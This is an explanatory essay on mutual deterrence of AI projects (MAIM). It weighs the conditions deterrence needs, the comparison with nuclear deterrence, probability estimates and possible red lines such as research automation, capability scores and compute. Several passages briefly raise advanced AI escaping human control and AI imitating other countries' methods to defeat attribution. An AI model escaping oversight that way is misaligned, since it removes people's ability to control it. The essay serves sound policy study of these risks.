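# Mutual Deterrence of AI Projects: The Conditions It Would Need and Which Are Missing

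## What is mutual deterrence of AI projects, and what must be true for it to work?

Mutual deterrence of AI projects is a proposed arrangement in which rival states keep each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government that expects its rivals to sabotage such a project has less reason to start one. If its rivals expect the same, each side's restraint makes it easier for the other to hold back.

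The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under MAIM, rivals respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, which means attacking first to stop that state from gaining a future advantage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can strike first without suffering a devastating strike in return. Critics and defenders have argued since the paper's release about how closely MAIM resembles MAD.

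### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

To deter a state is to discourage it from doing something by attaching a penalty to it. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis breaks deterrence into a few parts. The deterrer wants to prevent an act, and the deterred is the state that might commit it. A red line marks the activity or threshold that would trigger a response. The threat is the deterrer's commitment to impose a penalty if the other state crosses that line. In a mutual arrangement, each state is both deterrer and deterred.

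Abecassis gives the example of Taiwan, which the United States tries to deter China from invading. The red line is the start of a large-scale attack, although Washington leaves this implicit under "strategic ambiguity". The threat is possible American military intervention and severe economic consequences, and it works if Beijing judges that these would outweigh the value of taking the island.

A threat of this kind can discourage an act in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. For example, arming Taiwan's own forces makes a landing harder. Deterrence by punishment adds a separate penalty, such as sanctions, so that even a successful invasion would leave China worse off. Suppose a state values a prize at 100 and thinks it has an even chance of winning it, so the attempt is worth 50 on average. Denial that cuts the chance to one in ten lowers that value to 10. A punishment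 of 40 that follows whether or not the attempt succeeds also lowers it to 10, without changing the chance of success.

Strategists often trust deterrence by denial more than deterrence by punishment. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study for the US Army, reviews the reasons. A potential aggressor can see defensive forces but has to guess whether the other side would carry out a punishment. Carrying it out also risks further escalation.

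The same study compared theory with 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to protect another country from attack, and with four detailed case studies. The aggressor's motivation was the first and sometimes decisive factor. Weakly motivated states are easy to deter, but a state whose sense of threat verges on paranoia can be impossible to deter. Desperation seemed to cause aggression more often than opportunism did. The study therefore recommends pairing threats with reassurance, since even a very credible threat can fail when the other side sees no tolerable alternative to attacking. Strategists call this assurance, meaning a credible promise that a state will not suffer for holding back. The cases all concern invasions of territory, so they bear on AI projects only by analogy, but the point about desperation applies well to a contest in which each side fears for its existence.

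RAND's researchers also separate general deterrence, the ongoing effort to keep a rival from seriously considering an attack, from immediate deterrence, which is harder because it must stop an attack already in preparation. MAIM would be general deterrence most of the time. It would become immediate deterrence whenever a well-funded project neared the red line, with the money already spent and leaders' reputations tied to the result.

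### The MAIM proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence to act before the project finishes, because its survival would be at risk whether or not the rival kept control of the system. If the rival lost control, every country would be in danger. If it kept control, it could use the system to dominate or destroy its opponents.

Six months later, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, developed this argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure its rivals, they write, giving the example of American assurances to Russia. Other analysts doubt that superintelligence would bring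 such dominance, but governments' fear of it is enough for the threat of sabotage to arise.

The proposed red line is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors, as opposed to research in which people use AI as an aid. The line is drawn there because full automation could turn a small lead into a large one. Two countries a few months apart stay roughly matched while progress is gradual, but if one automates its research and progress accelerates, the same few months could become an enormous gap in capability. There would also be the least human oversight at that point, which raises the risk that nobody controls the result.

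In the proposal, the threatened responses form an escalation ladder. Espionage comes first, to learn what the rival is building, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis considers this order practical because each step gives the target a chance to back down before the next, and a deterrer that is unsure whether milder measures will suffice can try them first. Hendrycks and Khoja add that an early, limited attack can show a rival that it has crossed a line when all other communication has failed.

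Most steps on the ladder are denial, because they target the AI project itself; only the wider hostilities at the top are punishment. But the classic case for denial assumes forces that stay in place and resist an attack when it comes. Their presence shows resolve, and they do little harm to a state that doesn't attack. Under MAIM, the deterrer has to attack first, on the rival's territory, and against a project that the rival considers legitimate. This kind of denial therefore has the same difficulties as punishment, because the rival must guess whether the deterrer would really attack, and an attack could start a wider fight.

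The original paper argues that sabotage is relatively easy, and so MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article in TIME by the same authors, says instead that as nations wake up to the possibility, "we expect it will become the default regime". The evidence supports this prediction better than the claim that MAIM already exists. Hendrycks and Khoja can point to real weaknesses that make sabotage possible, such as huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury, lax security at most laboratories, and fragile supply chains for advanced chips. But deterrence also requires one government to make a threat and another to believe it. In April 2025, Abecassis wondered why, apart from export controls, the world had not yet seen threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress.

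The claim about the default also confused the debate. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), could not tell whether the paper was predicting MAIM or recommending it. Their article, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, assesses it as a prediction. In a comment beneath the article, a defender of the proposal conceded that the paper could have been clearer, then separated the two claims. The descriptive claim is that states can watch and cripple rival projects that depend on vast concentrations of computing power, and have reason to. The recommendation is that states should work to keep things that way even if AI development becomes easier to hide, disperse or protect.

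Several measures follow from that recommendation:

- Governments would spell out the escalation ladder in advance, so that a rival could tell a limited act of sabotage from the opening of a war.
- They would discuss red lines with each other through official and unofficial channels, and revise them as the technology changes.
- They would hold back from hardening their AI projects against attack, and might agree to keep their computing power concentrated.
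- They would build data centres far from cities and critical infrastructure, so that an attack would cost fewer lives.
- They would accept transparency measures and, in the more stable forms of the regime, inspections.

The third measure is the strangest for a government to accept because it means deliberately leaving a prized national asset exposed, but it follows from the logic of deterrence. The threat of sabotage cannot deter a project that nobody can sabotage, and a rival may see fortification as preparation for a bid for dominance.

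Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, want it to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a regime based on verification. They do not expect it to last for generations. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a more sceptical paper on the risks of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across the board, also predicts that any such deterrence would be temporary. Its reason is that as hardware and algorithms improve, a dangerous project needs less of the conspicuous infrastructure that makes it a target.

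### The seven conditions

Abecassis drew on earlier work by Michael Mazarr, the lead author of the RAND study, to compile a checklist for deterrence of any kind:

1. The deterred state cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can detect when a state crosses the line.
3. The deterrer can communicate clearly where the line is.
4. The deterred state believes that the deterrer is able to carry out its threat.
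5. The deterred state believes that the deterrer is willing to carry it out, despite the costs to itself.
6. The threatened cost is larger than what the deterred state stands to gain.
7. The deterred state takes costs and benefits into account when it decides.

Conditions 1 to 3 concern the line, 4 and 5 the threat, and 6 and 7 the threatened state's decision. Condition 7 requires only that leaders consider consequences at all, not that they be perfectly rational.

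Condition 6 implicitly compares making the attempt with holding back, and holding back may look terrible to a government that expects a rival to race ahead in secret. A threat can then fail even if it seems large enough to outweigh the prize. Assurance is not a separate item on the list, but it probably should be for a contest over superintelligence, since each state's fear of the other's project is a large part of its reason to build. Abecassis comes close to this at the end of the essay, where he suggests research into regimes that combine threats with inducements and credible promises to share benefits.

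His own verdict on MAIM was unfavourable. He thought its most serious flaw was the lack of a clear, effective line that outsiders can monitor. He also doubted that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state, or that delay would outweigh a prize as large as world dominance. Still, he credited the proposal with identifying the central problem, that states will not stand by while a rival develops AI without limits.

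### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney based their doubts on a comparison with nuclear deterrence. They listed seven features that, in their analysis, made nuclear deterrence work, and judged that for AI projects four are missing and three are uncertain. The right-hand column of the table below matches each feature with the nearest of Abecassis's conditions.

| What made nuclear deterrence work | The position with AI projects | Nearest condition |
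|---|---|---|
| A clear red line: a nuclear attack | Missing: progress is gradual, with no single unmistakable event | 1 and 3 |
| Clear sight of an incoming attack | Missing: states may hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge what a system can do | 2 |
| Clear attribution of an attack | Missing: advanced AI could imitate another country's methods | None |
| Retaliatory forces that survive a first strike | Uncertain: nobody knows what future AI attacks could disable | Part of 4 |
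| Retaliation that almost certainly succeeds | Uncertain: sabotage may fail, and the target can rebuild or move | 4 |
| Weapons that are hard to lose control of | Uncertain: advanced AI may escape human control | None |
| Both sides understand the situation | Missing so far: governments do not yet think in these terms | 3 and 7 |

The nuclear list does not include potency, which is whether the threatened loss outweighs the gain. Potency was hardly in doubt with nuclear weapons, because no gain would make up for the loss of a country's cities. The will to carry out the threat was also easier to assume, since a state already under nuclear attack has little left to protect by holding back. Under MAIM, the threatened loss is far smaller, the loss or delay of a project, and a state still at peace would have to carry out the threat. Conditions 5 and 6 therefore need an argument for AI that was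 largely unnecessary for nuclear weapons.

Mutual understanding, the last entry in the table, may be harder to achieve than it seems. *Against racing to AGI* observes that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that in any such system someone may not get the message. A government that doesn't know its new data centre counts as a provocation cannot take the threat into account. The nuclear powers could learn from Hiroshima and many years of tests, but there has been no comparable demonstration of a superintelligence or of a campaign of sabotage against one.

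### Prevention in place of retaliation

Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that critics had wrongly judged MAIM by the standards of MAD. MAD rests on retaliation, so each side must keep enough weapons safe to strike back if attacked. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a rival's project because it sees the project as an imminent threat, whether or not the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM therefore requires neither a secure retaliatory force nor attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who was behind it. They add that MAD survived even though several of its textbook assumptions held only imperfectly in practice.

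Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption. Strategists more often use that word for a strike against an enemy who is about to attack, and call a strike against a rival's future advantage preventive. "Preventive" fits MAIM better in most cases, although Hendrycks and Khoja would say that a project on the verge of superintelligence is as imminent a danger as missiles ready to launch.

A formal model supports their main point, perhaps more than its authors intended. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to contrast a race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. Let V be the value of winning a nuclear war by striking first, D the destruction that follows if the other side manages to strike back, I the cost of making the attempt, and π the probability that the first strike wipes out the other side's arsenal. The attacker is indifferent between striking and waiting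 when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0,

and so it attacks only if the prize exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If the first strike has an even chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 102 for the strike to be worthwhile. If well-protected submarines and silos cut that chance to 1%, the prize must be worth more than 10,000. Secure retaliation creates stability by raising the required prize so much that both sides can safely wait.

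According to the model, no one in the AGI race has a credible second strike. Waiting protects no one, because a leader that succeeds and keeps control of its system dominates the followers completely, and a leader that loses control ruins them along with itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja can accept all of this. If retaliation after the event is impossible, a deterrer has to act before it, as MAIM proposes. A nuclear power could respond late because its surviving missiles were as much of a threat an hour after the attack as before it. Under MAIM, a late response is useless. MAIM therefore depends on warning time, the interval between a detectable crossing of the line and the point at which sabotage can no longer help, and on sabotage that works within it. Retaliation also remains a risk for the deterrer, because the state whose project it attacks may still have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney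 point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left room for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

Of the seven conditions, five come through the reply intact, and some of those become more demanding.

The unwanted act must still lie behind the line (condition 1), and the deterrer must still be able to see a crossing (condition 2), but now early enough to stop the project. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges, and switching from retaliation to prevention doesn't make it easier. Capability (condition 4) now means being able to stop a project before it finishes, rather than being able to survive an attack and hit back. Will (condition 5) is harder to establish because the deterrer has to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja expect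 norms to shift as governments grasp the stakes, and they describe sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power. That may turn out to be right, but it is a forecast about how leaders will come to think. Responsiveness to costs (condition 7) is also still necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja find complaints about MAD's assumption of rationality unhelpful, but their own case depends on governments changing course when the risks rise.

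Condition 3 is disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise lines fixed in advance. They point out that the United States has never said exactly how damaging a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold. The RAND study by Mazarr and colleagues, however, found no identifiable case in which American protection of another country failed while the United States was entirely clear about its interests and intent. The two positions are partly compatible, because a threat can be vague about the exact threshold and still be clear about the kind of act it covers. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves reject "AGI" as too vague a line. But vagueness is a bigger problem for AI projects than for attacks on a power grid, because everyone can recognise such an attack, while governments do not yet share a picture of what a forbidden AI project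 looks like.

Condition 6 is also in dispute, because the reply lowers the standard of success. Critics had argued that a state would lose no more by having its project sabotaged than by giving it up voluntarily, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM is useful even against a state that races on regardless. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Both effects are plausible and would hamper the state, but a state that carries on under sabotage has not been deterred. Deterrence in the ordinary sense still requires the threatened loss to outweigh the prize. Hendrycks and Khoja tacitly grant this when they say they do not believe a state would pursue dominance at all costs once it expected such a robust response.

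Of the features on the nuclear list, the reply removes the need for retaliatory forces that survive a first strike, but attribution remains contested. Firm control over nuclear weapons helped make the standoff tolerable, whereas in MAIM the danger that a rival will lose control of its AI is one of the reasons for threatening it.

### How likely premises make an unlikely whole

A checklist shows what deterrence needs without saying how likely it is to come about. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by IAPS, attempted an estimate after Hendrycks and Khoja had replied to their critics. For simplicity he assumed that the United States leads in AI and China does the deterring, while noting that the same logic would apply with the roles reversed, or to Russia, which may have more reason to turn to sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete. The argument for MAIM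 then becomes a chain of three premises, to each of which Delaney attached a rough personal probability:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. Given that expectation, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60%).
3. Given both of these, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

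Delaney collected reasons for and against each premise. In favor of the first, China has capable intelligence services and every reason to follow American progress, and a takeoff lasting months or years would give it time to notice. But many influential people in China doubt that current AI methods lead to superintelligence, and nuclear weapons might protect the country even from a superintelligent opponent. In favor of the second, China would not trust American promises about what would happen after the United States won. But it would fear escalation, and it might prefer to copy or steal American advances. In favor of the third, American voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving dominance, and China might offer to restrain its own projects in exchange. But the United States could dismiss the threat as a bluff or continue its projects in protected and dispersed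 facilities.

All three premises have to hold, so the probabilities multiply:

0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25.

Delaney thinks each premise is more likely true than false, but he puts the probability that all of them are true at only one in four. He describes the premises as largely independent, but the calculation is valid even if they are not, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

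The result depends on what counts as success. The first two figures alone give 42%, which by Delaney's definitions is the chance that Chinese attacks set American AI back by six months or more, whatever the United States does next. The chain also omits the outcome MAIM's defenders would like best, in which the United States foresees the whole sequence and never races, so China has nothing to attack. Delaney recognises that such expectations would affect the American decision to race, but he does not quantify the effect. One in four may therefore underestimate the chance that deterrence works, but it is still a fair reason not to treat MAIM as the default.

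Delaney treats whether MAIM would be desirable as a separate question. The answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would improve the chances of making superintelligence safe, and how one values a future shared by the United States and China compared with one dominated by the United States. Someone could think MAIM unlikely and still want to bring it about, or think it likely and want to prevent it.

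The same calculation gives a lower probability for the seven conditions, because there are more of them. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, there would be a 48% chance that all seven held. At 80% each, the chance would be 21%. Each condition would need a chance of about 91% for all seven to have an even chance of holding together.

In practice, some of the conditions would tend to hold or fail together. A good inspection system, for instance, would help a deterrer see a crossing and help both sides agree on what counts as one. Such links make the probability that all the conditions hold higher than the product of their separate probabilities, but never higher than the probability of the least likely condition.

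The conditions also come in degrees, and strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100 and would certainly succeed if left alone. If its rival has a 30% chance of detecting the project in time, and always destroys what it detects, the attempt still has an expected value of 70, so denial alone will hardly discourage it. If detection also brings a punishment of 200, the expected value drops to 10. A deterrer that is unlikely to detect its rival's projects therefore has to threaten something much worse than the loss of the project, which moves it towards the top of the escalation ladder.

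## Where could a red line be drawn?

To build a powerful AI model, a developer acquires chips and a data centre to house them, runs a very large training computation, obtains a model with certain abilities, and may then use copies of it to design the next model. A red line could be drawn at any of these stages. An early line gives a rival the most time to react but forbids a great deal of harmless work. The MAIM proposal draws its line at the last stage, which forbids little but leaves almost no time to react.

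### Fully automated AI research

To illustrate an intelligence recursion, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. A developer that ran 10,000 copies would, in theory, have the labour of a million researchers. They do not assume that progress would speed up nearly that much, but they note that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A state would cross this line when AI systems carried out the whole research process without people.

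Estimates of the warning time differ widely. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. Abecassis had already written in his MIRI essay that others find a much faster recursion plausible, and that in any case a state that waits for this line is reacting at the last possible moment. Delay also matters more once research has accelerated. If progress runs at ten times its old speed, a government that spends three months confirming a crossing and choosing a response has allowed as much progress as two and a half years would have brought before.

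A red line at automated AI research is attractive because it would forbid little else. Companies could still sell AI, and researchers could still use it as an assistant. Without exceptions, however, the line would also forbid automated safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study of how well models judge safety research proposals, notes that automating safety work might become necessary if automated AI development outpaces the ability to control its risks. An exemption for safety research would be easy to abuse, because experiments on training and controlling a model often resemble experiments on improving it.

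The word "fully" causes a further problem. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the steps in research and completes them in almost no time, while people need as long as before for the rest. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s).

If automated steps took no time, automating half of the work would make research twice as fast, automating 90% would make it ten times as fast, and automating 99% a hundred times. Real research is less orderly than this, but by this formula a state could make a decade of progress in a year while people still did a tenth of the work, and it could truthfully deny that its research was fully automated. A red line at full automation would therefore fail the first condition for deterrence, that nobody can do the unwanted thing without crossing the line.

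### A measured dangerous capability

Governments could instead draw the line at what a model can do. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists autonomous AI research, highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology as critical capabilities. A state would cross the line by building a model that scored above an agreed threshold on a test of any one of them.

This gives more warning than a line at the recursion, since a developer must have a capable model before it can deploy thousands of copies. But the extra time may be short. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a cooling-off period of some days before a company uses a new model for AI research, so that evaluators can examine it first. That would help the evaluators, but a foreign government would hardly have time to learn that the model exists.

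A capability line would also forbid more than its wording suggests. Someone who can find flaws in software can repair them as well as exploit them, and knowledge of viruses is useful in medicine. More importantly, developers cannot easily halt progress in one field while continuing in the others. Abecassis gives the example of a model that a company expects to be the best available at programming, which will probably also be better at AI research whether or not the company wanted that. In practice, a limit on research ability would therefore also limit programming ability, and perhaps general ability. Developers also cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software vulnerabilities. They can make a finished model more capable by training it further or giving it better tools, so a model that passes a test could still cross the line a few months later.

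Measurement is the other difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called a time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to a model. They then estimate how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This indicates how difficult a task the model can manage, but does not measure how long it can work unattended.

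*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

At this speed, small measurement errors matter. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). At the current rate of doubling, models take about 13 months to get from the bottom of that range to the top. METR has since added longer tasks, which should help at the upper end. But ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times,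 as large as the ordinary spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Models would then appear to reach a given horizon about four months early or late. That matters little for studying the long-run trend, which survived every variation of the analysis, but four months could be all the warning time a deterrer has.

The time-horizon scale is uneven too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A red line only has to separate the models above it from those below, but a government needs to know how hard the remaining steps are to predict when a rival will reach the line.

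Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that such scores are a good guide to performance on real work. He compares estimates extrapolated from METR's tests with data that OpenAI and Google have released on AI use inside their companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. With a gap this large, the choice of tasks could matter more than the choice of threshold. The same model might be far over the line on tidy test problems and well short of it in a working laboratory.

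Companies have begun to argue about a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this loss. Developers would stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to go on. Using loss would allow more warning time, because developers can measure it before the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward to solve problems and act as an assistant.

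Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but said it has serious drawbacks as a limit. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin) reports the figures behind this argument in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137. A limit barring models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. A developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. It could also respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

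Kaplan prefers to track several measures together, including general capability after training and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is sensible for companies that admit outside evaluators. The disadvantage for deterrence is that two governments could disagree about how to weigh the measures, and each could find one that supported its case.

### An amount of training compute

Compute seems to avoid these problems because developers can count it. A state would cross a compute line if it carried out a single training run that used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A developer knows roughly how large a run will be before starting it, and a large run takes weeks or months, so the warning could begin well before the model exists. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define frontier models, which carry safety obligations.

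Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 undermined that threshold. According to Jiqizhixin, Kaplan and his colleague Sam McCandlish revealed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. Outsiders had usually overestimated the figure. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting more ability from the same computation. He thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research.

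A fixed compute line therefore permits more capable models every year. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a sixth each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. Anthropic has called since June 2026 for lowering the legal threshold to 10^25. On the same assumption, that tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would bar more companies and universities with no interest in superintelligence from large training runs.

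A rival that believed the outside overestimates could have concluded that Anthropic had crossed a line at 10^26 operations when it hadn't, and might have attacked a project that was keeping to the rules. A rival that correctly counted fewer than 10^26 operations could just as easily conclude, wrongly, that the model was harmless.

Almost two years earlier, Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pretraining were losing their basis, because companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason longer before answering. But Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. There is also some evidence that large runs remain useful for finding better methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent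 algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that bring little benefit in small runs and much more in large ones. A cap on run size would deny a developer some of these improvements, although Davidson suspects that the effect on an accelerating research process would be small.

All this suggests drawing the red line at a project's total compute rather than at the size of a single training run. A developer with a vast stock of chips can do much dangerous research in small pieces, each below any threshold for a single run.

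### Large data centres and chip plants

The earliest of the four lines would apply to hardware. Abecassis suggests drawing it at advanced chip fabrication or at the concentration of compute in data centres. This line would prevent advanced AI development altogether instead of interrupting it near the end. A state would cross it by starting to build a data centre above an agreed size or a plant able to make the most advanced chips.

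This line gives the longest warning, since a state has to finish the building, install the equipment and train a model before the danger arises. It also forbids the most, because a data centre that can train a dangerous model can also run a hospital's software or train a model for drug discovery, and outsiders may not be able to tell its purpose. Abecassis accepts that this line would delay other benefits of advanced AI.

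A ban on new construction also does nothing about the chips already installed, which can train more capable models each year as algorithms improve. Rivals could therefore take the dangerous step without crossing the red line, unless governments also limited how existing data centres were used or had some of them dismantled. The threat is also harder to justify the further the red line is from the dangerous step. Wildeford and Delaney observe that states now regard AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. A state that threatened a half-built data centre would have to persuade the world that an ordinary commercial investment was a step towards war.

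### Small steps up a slope

Compute, capability and research automation all increase gradually, so a state can approach any of these lines in small steps. Strategists call this salami slicing. Each step is too small to justify a response, but together the steps get the aggressor everything it wanted.

Suppose a government rates the harm it would suffer from a rival's superintelligence at 100 and the harm it would suffer from attacking at 30. If the rival advances in ten equal steps, each step adds only 10, which is too little to justify an attack. A far-sighted government would compare the harm from attacking with the harm from all the remaining steps, and would attack. But that reasoning applies almost as well at the third step as at the sixth. At each step the government loses little by waiting a bit longer in the hope that the rival will stop, and the rival cannot tell which step will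 trigger an attack. A conspicuous line solves this by singling out one step in advance.

Recent releases show how small each step in capability can be. Jiqizhixin reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 169.9 on Anthropic's capability index. Fable 5.1 then scored 174.6, Opus 5.5 scored 177.4, and Fable 5.2, the strongest model on sale by November, scored 179.4. Each release gained less than five points over the one before, but together they gained 9.5, more than the gap between OpenAI's o1 and o3. Anthropic also had an unreleased model at 186.3 in November, so a red line that applied only to products would have missed the most capable system.

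Research automation follows the same pattern. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used unusually deep access to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (uncertainty range about 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

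If AI alone accounted for the doubling, the formula above would put the automated share of research at about half. This is a rough estimate, but it is far more automation than the assistance that *Superintelligence Strategy* contrasted with a recursion in 2025. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR reports that even people inside the company could plausibly interpret much of the evidence in several ways, and that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. A foreign government would have much less evidence than the company or the evaluators had.

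Results for individual research skills are mixed and depend on the measure used. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, the model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill could not decide the outcome. Compared with the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

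On this measure, the best models had doubled their efficiency every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months since. But when Jaffe and Sherburn scored the final results instead, they found a steady doubling every 14.6 months. A government could cite the three-month figure as evidence that a rival had entered a new and dangerous phase, and the rival could cite the 14.6-month figure from the same experiment in reply.

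Models remain weaker at deciding what is worth doing. In METR's November tests, its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When Baig and colleagues asked models which of two safety research proposals was better, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other about 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The models matched human communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

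Full automation of AI research had not arrived by December 2026, but the leading companies were well on the way to it. Automation is increasing gradually, and the recursion would begin at a point near full automation that nobody can locate precisely in advance. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the most promising way to define a red line, because its measures include the share of AI research that AI itself performs. Governments could set the line at a particular share, perhaps well below 100%. They would first have to agree on what counts as a unit of research, and somebody other than the company would have to do the counting.

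### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. They note that the US threshold for nuclear retaliation is vague, yet no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. They add that undefined legal terms such as "reasonable" constrain behaviour every day, while they consider tax law, which relies on precise rules, particularly fragile. They think states can start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks.

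The cyber example carries over only in part, because an attack on the grid is unmistakable and the gradual improvement of an AI project is not. The nuclear threat also doesn't stop states from constantly breaking into one another's networks in less destructive ways. A vague red line for AI may likewise deter an open dash for superintelligence but not a gradual approach to it. The grid's survival is also weak evidence that the vague threat works, since rivals may have had no reason to attack it outside a war.

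The legal example depends on courts. When two people dispute what "reasonable" care required, a judge neither chose decides the case, the loser can appeal, and the ruling clarifies the standard for everyone else. Under MAIM, the state that feels threatened decides whether its rival's conduct was reasonable and communicates its decision through sabotage, so precedents would accumulate only through attacks.

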